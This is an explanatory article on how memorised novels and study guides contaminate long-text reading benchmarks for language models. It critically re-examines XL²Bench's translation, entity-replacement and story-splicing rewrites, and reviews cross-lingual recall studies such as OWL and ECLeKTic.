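# Rewriting long test texts to counter benchmark contamination: translation, entity replacement and inserted stories

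## Why can a model answer questions about a long text without reading it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) test how well they read long texts. The tester gives the model a question along with a whole novel, article or report, and the model has to find the answer in the text. The text must fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. In *SagaScale* (2026), Du, Hu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on English novels that average more than 250,000 tokens. Most of the models had windows between 128,000 and 1 million tokens.

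Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model can later reproduce some of that text from its weights. A well-known novel has usually been online for years before someone writes a reading test about it, so the model may be able to answer the questions without using the copy provided in the test.

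This problem is called contamination, which means that a model's training data contain test questions, their answers, or the texts they are about. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, count only the test samples themselves. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish training data that contain only a test's input text from training data that also contain the answers. They regard some overlap as inevitable for now, since developers scrape training data from the web in bulk and filter them imperfectly. The wide definition is more useful for reading tests, because a leaked novel contains the answers to questions about it, whereas a model still has to solve a maths problem that leaks without its solution.

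### Test items, source texts and facts about a work

A model can have learned three different things that help on such a test. The first is the test questions and their answers, copied from a web page into the training data. This is common with popular benchmarks. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models showed signs of having memorised, on average, 72.5% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The second is the source text, word for word or nearly so. The third is facts about the work, learned from plot summaries, reviews, study guides or scripts of adaptations.

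A model's knowledge of a book can come from sources other than the book itself. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) prompted DeepSeek-R1 for the plot of Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle*, with an instruction to exclude adaptations. The model's answer was still based on the Amazon television series.

A model may have seen questions about a famous novel, its full text and summaries of it during training. Test builders favour famous novels, so many question sets cover them. The annotators who wrote the questions for *NovelQA* (2024), a benchmark by Wang, Ning and colleagues, chose novels they had already read, which tilts the test towards well-known books. Generations of students have summarised famous novels, and free sites such as Project Gutenberg carry complete copies of those that are old enough.

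If a developer deletes every copy of the test items from the training data, a model can't memorize from it that the answer to question 14 is B. But the novel and its study guides remain in the data, so the model can still learn who marries whom.

### Finding out which novels GPT-4 knew

OpenAI did not disclose what it had trained GPT-4 on, so Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested whether the model had memorized specific books. They drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one personal name and no other names. They masked that name and had the model fill it in, a test they called a name cloze. In one example, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, somebody and his family go to the farm after heavy rain with seed-yams, hoes and machetes, and the missing name is Okonkwo.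 The passages give almost no clues to the name for someone who doesn't remember the book. One of the researchers attempted the whole test and scored 0%, while answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%.

GPT-4 filled in 98% of the names from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first *Harry Potter* book and 62% from *Pride and Prejudice*. These were extreme cases, and its average was 24% on the novels from before 1923 and 2% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

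GPT-4's name-cloze accuracy was generally higher for books that appear more often on the web. The rank correlation between accuracy and the number of Google results for short strings from the book was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works. For books still in copyright, the strings appeared in full copies and also on pages such as Goodreads reviews, Quizlet flashcards and LitCharts study guides, which contain facts about a novel as well as pieces of its text.

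A second experiment bears more directly on reading tests. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage and had it estimate the year in which the book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the lowest tenth. The researchers suggest that the model may have identified the book, say *Pride and Prejudice*, and used a fact it had learned about it, rather than inferring the date from the prose. Identifying a book from a passage is source recognition, and a test that supplies the entire novel gives the model ample opportunity to do it.

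### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Supplying a missing name is a long way from reciting a novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured the reciting directly. They worked with 200 books and 14 models whose weights are public, which allowed them to read off the probability of every token. Their procedure takes 100 tokens of a book, feeds the model the first 50, and computes the probability p that it continues with exactly the next 50:

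p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability of one correct token given everything before it. Such products shrink quickly. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reach a p of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which takes an average (geometric mean) of about 87% per token. They then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation.

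Coverage was close to zero for most books and most models. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Its coverage was about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* book and about 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, but below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The model regenerated the whole *Harry Potter* book almost exactly from only the opening fragment "Mr. and Mrs. D", with some help getting past the ends of chapters.

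Two control experiments make lucky guessing an unlikely explanation for the result. The Llama models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only a few stretches of the copyrighted book in the comparison. All of them were famous quotations that circulate widely online, so a model can learn some of a book's text even when the book itself is left out of the training data.

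Commercial models can memorize whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered *Harry Potter* and *1984* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. A different paper reported that fine-tuned models (models given further training) reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that that study's headline measure accepts matches of five words, where the usual minimum is about 37, and that its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall. The objection looks right, since five-word matches are common in English. All of these measurements concern models released before 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable book-by-book study of a newer one.

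### The closed-book test

A test builder can check particular questions more simply by leaving the text out. In this closed-book test, the model gets only the question and, usually, the book's title. A correct answer then comes from recall of what the model learned in training, from general knowledge, or from a guess.

NovelQA, an early example, has 2,305 questions that annotators wrote about 89 novels. Without the novels, GPT-4 answered 60.94% correctly when given four options and 34.30% when given none. With the novels, it answered 71.80% and 46.88% correctly. Because the questions were newly written, leaked test items are unlikely to explain the scores without the novels. GPT-4 must have used what it learned in training from the novels or from writing about them, or guessed correctly.

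Free answers measure recall better than four-option questions, where lucky guesses raise scores considerably. A model that knew 48% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 61%, about what GPT-4 scored. But 48% is still well above the 34.30% for free answers, probably because a vague memory of a plot is enough to pick the right option but not to write the answer.

A correct closed-book answer shows that the question does not require reading. It does not show which of the three kinds of learning the answer came from, or that the model would have failed to find it in the text.

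One wrong closed-book answer does not prove that the correct answer is absent from a model's weights. To filter questions for SagaScale, Du and colleagues put each one to four strong models of 2025 without the books and dropped it if any of the four answered correctly. They then repeated the test on the remaining questions with the same prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four models, answered 10.4% of them correctly. Its answers or the grading may have varied between runs.

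A model may also recall more of a text when given a longer prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when they prompted it with 50 tokens at a time, and nearly 80% when they prompted it with 800. A closed-book question is a very short prompt, so supplying the full novel may trigger recall that the question alone did not.

Builders also differ in how strictly they filter. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, removed a question only if at least two of three models answered it correctly without the text, and let the models abstain. This keeps one lucky guess from eliminating a question, and the filter removed 190 of 1,604 questions. SagaScale shrank from 11,584 questions to 1,124, mostly at the closed-book step. The best closed-book score on the remaining questions was 11.7%, against 79.6% for the best model with the text,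 so the filter was effective.

Telling the model to ignore its memory of a text would take less work than rewriting the text. The full-text prompts in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) included an instruction not to use prior knowledge, and left out the title and author. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model followed the instruction.

### What recall does to a score

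A simple model shows how much recall can distort a result. Let r be the share of questions that the model answers correctly from recall, and c its success rate at reading on the remaining questions. Its score S is then

S = r + (1 − r)c

For illustration, suppose a model recalls the answers to 40% of the questions (r = 0.4) and answers half of the rest correctly by reading (c = 0.5). Its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it reads no better on the questions it remembers than on the others, its reading accuracy is 50%, even though it scores 70%. Recall also shrinks the differences between models' scores. With r still at 0.4, another model that reads 70% of the questions correctly scores 0.82, so a 20-point gap in reading accuracy becomes a 12-point gap in scores.

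The score alone is not enough to determine r and c. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text but score 0.10 and 0.50 without it. Using the score without the text as r gives a c of 0.56 for the first system and 0.20 for the second.

The same arithmetic gives only a rough comparison of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on NovelQA, because GPT-4 received less of the longest novels. Its context window was 128,000 tokens, against 200,000 for Claude 2.1, and Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of novels that did not fit. With the text, the two models nearly tied on free answers, at 46.88% for GPT-4 and 46.04% for Claude 2.1. Their closed-book scores were 34.30% and 22.36%, which puts c at about 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for Claude 2.1. Taken alone, that gap would make Claude 2.1 much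 the better reader, but GPT-4's low c partly reflects questions about chapters it never received.

The formula assumes that a model which can recall an answer will still give that answer when it has the text, which may not be true. The questions a model cannot recall may also be harder to answer from the text, because they tend to be about minor details. So c is best treated as a rough guide to reading ability.

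### Why builders rewrite old tests

The obvious remedy is a new test, but new tests can be expensive, and a program can rewrite an existing one for far less. Sun and colleagues cite a cost of more than $120,000 for GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, or roughly $270 a question. For Humanity's Last Exam, a larger collection of very hard questions, they cite $500,000. They add that some older benchmarks are still good, and that retiring them would waste the work that went into them.

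Questions for tests on novels are cheap to write. The annotation for NovelQA cost only about $3,500, since literature students can quickly write questions about books they know. A new novel of 200,000 tokens is expensive, however, and a recently published one stays unfamiliar only until developers train the next models on it. New questions about an old novel leave the model's memory of the text, and of everything written about it, as useful as before. To make that memory less useful, a test builder who keeps the old novel has to change the novel itself.

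## How did XL²Bench translate, rename and splice novels, and what did its test show?

By 2024 several test builders were altering the texts they used. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) lists the main approaches. The teams behind L-Eval and BAMBOO, two benchmarks from 2023, replaced keywords and function names. The ∞Bench team replaced key entities in novels, and the LV-Eval team also rewrote whole sentences. Other builders used texts newer than the models.

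Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *XL²Bench*, rewrote the same novels in three ways: translation, entity replacement (consistently substituting names, places, times and other key terms) and story splicing (inserting a new story, with questions about it). They then compared a model's scores on all the versions. On most tasks the scores fell sharply under each rewrite. The researchers took this as a sign that they had reduced the effect of contamination, but the detailed figures make that doubtful.

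### The novels, the questions and the scoring

XL²Bench covers novels, scientific papers and Chinese laws. Ni and colleagues applied the three rewrites only to the fiction, which accounts for about 6,100 of the 632,000 questions. Legal cases account for more than 588,000. The benchmark appears to use 30 Chinese and 27 English novels, judging by the tasks that have one question per novel. The Chinese novels average about 580,000 characters, and most of the English tasks use texts that average around 115,000 words.

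The fiction part has 13 subtasks. In content location, the model receives a passage and must say where it appears in the novel. In content retrieval, it receives a location and must give the passage found there. Chapter counting requires only a number. The other ten subtasks require written answers. The model may have to answer a detailed question, summarise a chapter or the whole novel, list the main events, or describe the background, a character or the relationship between two characters. In the most open-ended subtasks, it answers a question in the role of a character, reports the final event as a journalist inside the story, or writes a poem about the novel.

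For the location, retrieval and counting tasks, the researchers took the correct answers from the text. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the reference answers for the other ten tasks, and people checked them for mistakes such as a summary of the wrong novel or a protagonist from another book. If GPT-4-Turbo still got an answer wrong on a further attempt, a person wrote the correct one.

XL²Bench scores location, retrieval and counting by accuracy, and written answers by either BLEU or Rouge-L. Both of these measure how far the model's wording overlaps with that of the reference answer, without checking whether the answer is true. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and penalises answers shorter than the reference. Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and relates its length to the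 lengths of the two texts.

### One passage in three versions

To illustrate each rewrite, suppose an English novel contains the sentence "In the spring of 1912, Clara Whitmore rowed to Gull Island and hid her father's ring in the lighthouse." The test question is "Where did Clara Whitmore hide the ring?" and the reference answer is "In the lighthouse on Gull Island."

**Translation.** Ni and colleagues had a language model translate the English novels into Chinese and the Chinese novels into English, together with the questions and answers. The invented sentence becomes 1912年春天,克拉拉·惠特莫尔划船来到海鸥岛,把父亲的戒指藏在灯塔里。 The translator spells Clara's name by sound (Kelala) and translates Gull Island by meaning. The facts stay the same, so a model that connects the Chinese text with the English novel can still use what it remembers. This is a real possibility, because Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023)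 had found that training on translated test questions sharply raises scores on the originals. Ni and colleagues say they follow that paper, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

**Entity replacement.** A language model goes through a chapter or section and extracts key information such as names, places and times. It then generates a substitute for each item, which yields a list of pairs. For the invented sentence the list might be:

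- Clara Whitmore → Helen Marsh
- Gull Island → Heron Island
- 1912 → 1887

The researchers applied the pairs to the entire novel and to the questions and answers, leaving the plot unchanged. The sentence now reads "In the spring of 1887, Helen Marsh rowed to Heron Island and hid her father's ring in the lighthouse." The question is now where Helen Marsh hid the ring, and the answer is "In the lighthouse on Heron Island."

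Replacement can also damage a text. If the model works through a novel chapter by chapter, it may give the same person two different new names unless someone merges the chapters' lists of replacements. Chinese is harder still because it has no spaces between words. 高明 (Gao Ming) can be a person's name or an ordinary word meaning "brilliant", so a program that replaces every occurrence would also insert the new name where the text means "brilliant".

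**Story splicing.** The researchers inserted a short story into the novel as one of its chapters. The sentence "Now, let's pause the current story narration and turn to a new story" introduces it, and another sentence afterward announces the return to the novel. In the example, the new chapter might be about a baker named Tomas who finds a silver key in a loaf of bread. The test would then include the question "What did Tomas find in the loaf?", which a model cannot answer from its memory of the novel. The sentence about Clara Whitmore, the question about her ring and its answer all stay the same.

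Ni and colleagues describe how people checked the original benchmark's questions and answers, but they describe no such check of the rewritten novels. Readers therefore can't tell how often a translation lost a detail or a replacement went wrong.

### The scores before and after

XL²Bench tested whether its rewrites worked by running InternLM2-Chat-20B on the original fiction and on each rewritten version. This Chinese open-weight model from early 2024 has 20 billion weights and a context window of 200,000 tokens. The caption of the results table mentions six models, but the text names only this one. The scores for the original fiction also exactly match those reported elsewhere in the paper for InternLM2-Chat-20B on the Chinese novels. The experiment therefore covers one model and, apparently, only the Chinese novels, which would make the translated version English.

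The number of questions in the table is that of the original Chinese set.

| Subtask | Questions | Measure | Original | Translated | Renamed | Spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content location | 1,495 | Accuracy | 6.85 | 6.54 | 6.76 | 6.28 |
| Content retrieval | 299 | Accuracy | <1 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| Chapter counting | 30 | Accuracy | 53.33 | 52.16 | 53.33 | 53.33 |
| Question answering | 249 | BLEU | 9.82 | 5.05 | 6.48 | 3.39 |
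| Chapter summary | 167 | Rouge-L | 17.22 | 12.28 | 5.11 | 5.23 |
| Background summary | 30 | Rouge-L | 15.58 | 10.21 | 8.04 | 7.65 |
| Event extraction | 30 | Rouge-L | 18.61 | 10.80 | 11.72 | 4.46 |
| Summary of the novel | 30 | Rouge-L | 17.29 | 6.67 | 4.96 | 13.41 |
| Character description | 191 | Rouge-L | 21.98 | 2.28 | 3.33 | 2.49 |
| Relationship analysis | 193 | Rouge-L | 28.92 | 13.89 | 17.67 | 15.56 |
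| Role-play | 293 | BLEU | 11.65 | 12.36 | 12.12 | 13.79 |
| News report | 30 | BLEU | 16.67 | 11.89 | 11.84 | 12.68 |
| Poem | 30 | BLEU | 10.09 | 5.01 | 5.78 | 7.91 |

Accuracy hardly moved. Of the ten word-overlap scores, nine fell under every rewrite, while role-play rose slightly each time. The nine that fell average 17.4 on the original novels, 8.7 after translation, 8.3 after renaming and 8.1 after splicing. (Averaging BLEU with Rouge-L is crude, but it gives an idea of the size of the drops.)

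When reporting these figures, Ni and colleagues conclude that the rewrites can, to some extent, make a biased evaluation less likely. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the strategies are "indeed effective". They argue that the model did worse because it could no longer rely on memory.

That requires the model to have memorized enough of these novels to help it answer, which is plausible. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists about 710,000 documents from Chinese books and 500,000 from English ones in the training data. But Ni and colleagues ran no closed-book test, so we don't know how many of the questions InternLM2 could have answered without the text.

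The argument also requires that the rewrites did not lower the scores in some other way. The researchers could have checked this with a clean model (one not trained on the test) or an unseen-text control (the same rewrite applied to a novel the model cannot have seen), but they used neither. The results still provide some evidence on this point, the best of which comes from splicing.

### The spliced novels kept everything a model could remember

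After splicing, InternLM2's score for character description fell from 21.98 to 2.49, about as far as it fell when the researchers replaced the names. This drop is unexpected because splicing keeps the original novel, including its names and language, so anything the model had memorized about the characters should have been as useful as before.

New questions about the inserted stories could have lowered the average on the spliced test, but scores on the old questions must have fallen too. If the model had done as well as before on the old questions and scored zero on every new one, the average for character description would have fallen to 2.49 only with almost eight new questions for each old one. The original set has about six character descriptions per novel, so each short story would have needed around 50 characters to describe. Lost recall is a poor explanation for the lower scores on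 the old questions.

This dilution could plausibly explain the drops on some other subtasks. Relationship analysis fell from 28.92 to 15.56, which would take slightly less than one new question per old one if the model failed all the new ones. The summary of the whole novel fell only to 13.41. Interpreting these figures requires separate scores for the old and new questions, but the paper gives only combined scores. If the researchers scored only the new questions, the comparison would be even worse, because the original and spliced columns would cover different questions.

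The other rewrites also do not fit well with the explanation that the original scores depended on recall. Replacing the names did the least harm to relationship analysis and question answering. If the scores had depended on recall, it should have done particular harm to relationship analysis, where a good answer is full of names. The model's role-play scores also rose while its character description scores fell sharply, though a model that has lost its knowledge of the characters should be worse at speaking as one of them.

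### Some of the scores are suspiciously low

A normal paragraph would rarely score as low as 2 to 4 on Rouge-L, because two texts of some length in the same language nearly always share common words in the same order, even if one is wrong about everything.

Volunteers who ranked the outputs on five of the fiction subtasks consistently put two smaller models, InternLM2-Chat-7B and YaRN-Mistral-7B, in the last two places. Ni and colleagues describe the writing of both as disorganised and sometimes close to nonsense. On character description, which the volunteers did not rank, these models scored 6.92 and 8.35 on the original Chinese novels, while the much better 20B model scored between 2.28 and 3.33 after the rewrites. If the 20B model could no longer recall a novel, it should still write fluent descriptions, though with mistakes, and those ought to score higher than that.

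A technical fault is a more likely cause. The model may have returned very short or empty answers, or answered in a different language from the reference. The researchers may also have matched some answers with the wrong references. Which of these happened, if any did, cannot be determined from the published figures, but reading twenty or thirty of the model's answers would probably settle it.

Splicing could also cause such a mismatch. Inserting a story as chapter 10 turns the old chapter 10 into chapter 11. The chapter-summary task identifies chapters by number, so the researchers needed to update the later numbers in the questions. Otherwise, the model would have summarised one chapter while the reference answer described another. The paper does not mention any renumbering. Chapter-summary scores fell from 17.22 to 5.23 under splicing, but they also fell to 5.11 under renaming, which moves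 no chapters, so misnumbering explains at most part of the drop.

With 30 novels, no whole number of correct answers gives the 52.16% chapter-counting score in the translated column, since 15 correct answers make 50% and 16 make 53.33%. Either the translated test contained a different number of questions, or the researchers averaged several runs, or the figure is wrong.

### The model did not receive the whole novel

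Most of the Chinese novels were too long for InternLM2's 200,000-token window. *CLongEval* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese long-text benchmark that measures length with InternLM2's tokenizer, assumes at most about one token per Chinese character. At that rate, the window holds about a third of an average novel in XL²Bench, and even at one and a half characters per token it would hold only about half. Ni and colleagues cut the middle out of overlong inputs, because the beginning and the end may contain instructions or the question.

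The cut complicates every comparison in the table. An English translation has a different length in tokens from the Chinese original, so the cut removes a different share of the novel. It would also remove a story inserted near the middle, and the model would then face questions about text it had never received. The paper does not give the positions of the inserted stories. Their added length matters much less, because a story of 5,000 characters would add less than 1% to an average novel, far too little to halve the scores on the old questions.

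The cut also means that the researchers' explanation could be partly right. If a question is about a missing chapter, a model can answer only from memory or by guessing. After renaming, a model that remembers the chapter still cannot know the new names, so part of the drop under renaming may come from lost recall. This would not apply to splicing, which leaves the remembered names correct.

Chapter counting was probably unaffected because a model can count the chapters without reading the middle of the novel. If the chapters are numbered, the heading of the last one gives the answer, and that chapter remains when the middle is cut. Translating the novel or renaming its characters does not change the number. Splicing raises it by one, yet the score stayed at 53.33%, so either the model read the new number from the text or the researchers left both the headings and the answers unchanged.

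InternLM2 was also working at the limit of its abilities. Cai and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended its context window to 200,000 by changing how it encodes word positions. Their evidence that this worked was a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one planted piece of information in a long text. That is much easier than following a character through a novel. On the original Chinese novels, InternLM2 located fewer than 7% of passages and retrieved fewer than 1%. Clumsy translation or a muddled name could easily make the task harder for a model that was already doing so poorly.

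### Word overlap is a poor guide to correct answers

Rouge-L can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. For the invented question about Clara Whitmore's ring, the reference answer is "In the lighthouse on Gull Island". The correct answer "She hid it in the lighthouse" shares three of its six words, in order, with the reference and scores 50%. The wrong answer "In the chapel on Gull Island" shares five of six and scores 83%. BLEU has the same weakness because it also rewards matching words.

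Ni and colleagues acknowledge that word-overlap measures have serious limitations, so they also asked volunteers to rank the models' answers. The rankings show how misleading BLEU can be for InternLM2-Chat-20B. On question answering for the original Chinese novels, its BLEU score was 9.82, about a quarter of GPT-4-Turbo's 37.23. But the volunteers, who could declare ties, found the two models' answers almost equally good, giving InternLM2-Chat-20B an average rank of 1.23 and GPT-4-Turbo 1.06, where 1 is the best possible.

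So the score may have fallen from 9.82 to 5.05 or 3.39 because the model phrased its answers differently or made them longer, not because it got more questions wrong. The volunteers ranked answers about the original Chinese novels, but no one did the same for the rewritten ones.

Comparing scores across languages is riskier still. The same model scored 35.43 for question answering and 53.14 for role-play on the benchmark's English novels, against 9.82 and 11.65 on the Chinese ones. Both gaps are larger than any drop in the table, even though no text was rewritten. Language cannot be the only reason, because the English novels are different books and are, on average, short enough to fit into the context window. When the researchers translated the Chinese novels into English, the role-play score rose only to 12.36. Still, gaps this large within one benchmark make it unsafe to compare a Chinese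 score of 21.98 directly with an English score of 2.28.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty for the smaller subtasks. Five of the nine scores that fell are based on only 30 questions each, and the researchers report no error bars. Chance is much less likely to explain the fall in the character description score, which is based on 191 questions and dropped by roughly 85 to 90% under every rewrite.

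XL²Bench's rewrites may well have made remembering the novels useless for some questions. The inserted stories, if they were new, almost certainly did so for the questions about them. But we cannot tell from the experiment how much of any drop in scores came from lost recall, and the results for the spliced novels suggest that a large part had another cause. I would put little weight on the apparent ranking of the three rewrites, because it changes from one subtask to the next.

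Ni and colleagues marked the paper as "Work in progress" when they posted it in April 2024, and that version was still the only one in August 2025. It does not explain the collapse in character description. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on a model from 2026.

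## Does translating a text stop a model from recalling it?

Translation changes the wording of a novel but keeps its plot, order of events and characters, whose names usually stay the same or are respelled to match their sound. It should therefore hinder recall of the exact text much more than recall of the plot and characters.

Translation should reduce word-for-word recall most, because memorising the order of tokens in an English sentence does not directly help a model predict the next token in Chinese. Famous novels are a partial exception, because the model may also have memorised a published translation. Translation should reduce recall of facts less, since a model that connects 克拉拉·惠特莫尔 with Clara Whitmore can still use what it learned about the novel in English. XL²Bench could not show how often models make that connection.

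### Naming the book from a translated passage

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested source recognition directly in *OWL*. They chose 20 novels with published translations in Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Dracula*, *Dune* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. They matched passages from these translations with the English originals and checked the matches by hand. They then used Microsoft Translator to translate the English passages into Sesotho, Setswana, Yoruba, Malagasy, Maithili and Tahitian. They had searched bookshops and library catalogues and found no translations of the books into these six languages, so the new versions are very unlikely to be in any model's training data.

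The result was 31,540 aligned passages in ten languages. They are short, averaging about 60 tokens in English. Roughly half contain exactly one character's name, and the rest contain none.

Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 had to give the title and author of the book each passage came from. For passages containing a name, they also did a name cloze, the test Chang and colleagues had used on GPT-4, in which the model fills in a masked name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

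| | English | Published translations | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, title and author | 92.3 | 83.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o, name cloze | 38.6 | 19.7 | 6.3 |
| Average of models, title and author | 63.8 | 47.2 | 36.5 |
| The same, with the character's name masked | 33.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-4o recognised more than two thirds of the passages in translations that had not existed before the experiment. It might recognise more in better translations, since Microsoft Translator makes mistakes in languages with little text online.

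To estimate how much of this was luck, Srivastava and colleagues gave the models passages from nine books published in 2024. The models identified 0.1% of the passages and filled in 1.5% of the names. The 0.1% probably understates how much luck helped on the older books, because a model that doesn't recognise a passage tends to guess a famous title, which is always wrong for a book from 2024 but sometimes right for a classic. Answering "*Pride and Prejudice*, by Jane Austen" every time would have scored 6.3% on the passages with a character's name. Lucky guesses could therefore explain a good part of the 6.7% in the bottom row, but they explain very little of GPT-4o's 69.4%.

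The wrong answers show that models also guess the book from the language of the passage. For the Yoruba passages, the most common wrong answer was *Things Fall Apart*, a Nigerian novel that is not among the twenty.

### The names do most of the work

Masking the one character name in a passage roughly halved recognition in English, from 63.8% to 33.6%. In the new translations, it cut recognition by more than four fifths, from 36.5% to 6.7%. If masking and translation had acted independently, recognition in the masked new translations would have been about 19% (36.5 × 33.6 ÷ 63.8). Masking probably had a larger effect in translation because a masked English passage still has its original wording, which the models can recognize without the name.

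Llama 3.1 70B recognised 47.1% of the passages in published translations and 46.2% in new ones, so any Spanish or Turkish editions in its training data hardly helped. When the researchers masked the names, the gap widened, with the model recognising 17.5% of the passages in published translations and 8.4% in new ones.

Word order mattered much less. Srivastava and colleagues shuffled the words of each passage at random, which made the story unreadable but kept names such as "Hermione". Average recognition fell by only 6 to 7 points in the published translations and by 3 to 8 points in the new ones.

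OLMo 2 13B, whose training data were reportedly all in English, recognised more than 22% of the passages in five of the six new languages. Those five use the Latin alphabet, so names can keep their original spelling. The exception was Maithili, which is written in Devanagari. GPT-4o also scored lowest in Maithili, though its recognition score of 66.5% was not far below its scores in the other languages.

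Models can recognise some translated books even from passages that contain no character names. In the new translations, the model that did best on such passages from *Alice* recognised 70% of them, but it recognised less than 7% of those from the last *Harry Potter* book. *Alice* is full of events that happen in no other novel, and any competent translation keeps them.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on models from 2026.

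### From recognising a book to answering questions about it

OWL contains no questions about the plots. A model that recognises *Dracula* in Sesotho may still be unable to say what happens in chapter 12, either because it never learned this or because it can't retrieve it when reading and answering in Sesotho. GPT-4o supplied only 6.3% of the missing names in the new translations on the name cloze task, which seems to support this caution.

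However, the name cloze is a hard test of a model's recall of a translated novel. It hides the name, which is the best clue to the book, and asks for a detail of one passage. A reading test keeps the names and often asks about events that every plot summary mentions. It also supplies far more text. In OWL, recognition of translated passages was 14 to 16 points higher for passages of more than 100 tokens than for those under 50, and a novel has 100,000 tokens or more. A test builder should assume that a strong model will identify any well-known novel that has been translated but not otherwise changed.

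After that, the model is in much the same position as in a closed-book test. What it can recall depends on whether it can use facts learned in one language when working in another.

### Do facts carry over between languages?

Much of the evidence comes from ECLeKTic, a benchmark from 2025. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes the benchmark's questions as coming from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. The model answers each question from memory, both in that language and in translation. A correct answer to the translated question suggests that the model can recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Srivastava and colleagues object that the same fact may be on some other website in the second language, so the model could have learned it there.

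Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?*, ran ECLeKTic on 20 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7 and the Gemma 4 family. They asked each question ten times in each language, then fitted a straight line through zero to the success rates, with the original language on one axis and the translations on the other. A slope of 0.8 means the model answers translated questions correctly about 80% as often as the originals.

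The average slope was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't, so these models lost between a fifth and two fifths of their recall when a question was translated. Newer models had almost closed the gap on two reasoning benchmarks, but Bajpai and colleagues found no such progress on ECLeKTic.

If the slope is constant, every model can still recall the same share of the facts it knows after translation, so translation protects a test less well against models that remember more about the novel. OpenAI's two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, both had a slope of about 0.82, but the larger one answered 25.4% of the translated questions and the smaller one 18.0%, because the larger one knew more to begin with.

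ECLeKTic also tests obscure facts by design, whereas famous novels are widely known. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much fame matters. They continued training a small English-trained model on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 chosen facts, so the model could know these facts only from English. They tested it by having it choose the true statement from five similar ones, such as "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and the same sentence with Berlin.

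Of the facts it got right in English, the model got 39.9% right in Persian. The original model, which had no Persian in its training data, got 27.5% right, and blind guessing would give 20%. With all the Persian sentences left in, the figure was 59.7%. Oji and colleagues conclude that very little knowledge transfers between the languages. But the results depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English training data. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, the model did hardly better than the original. For those with between 100,000 and 10 million, it got 46 to 51% right. The characters of *Pride and Prejudice* are presumably nearer the upper end of this range, so translating the novel may prevent less recall than the average suggests. The model had only 572 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and large models may behave differently.

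Translation hinders recall less when a model reasons before answering. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, using models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They prompted the model to consider which language a fact was likely to come from, reason in that language and then translate its answer back. This raised accuracy on the translated ECLeKTic questions by about 15 points, to 53.1%. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it by only 6 points, so most of the gain came from switching languages. The best method, which combined answers from several attempts, raised accuracy by about 21 points.

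These gains required special prompts, but Bajpai and colleagues found that letting the Gemini models think before they answered also improved transfer. They did not see the models translate whole questions into English. Translating a test is therefore probably less effective against models that reason at length than the experiments on direct answers suggest.

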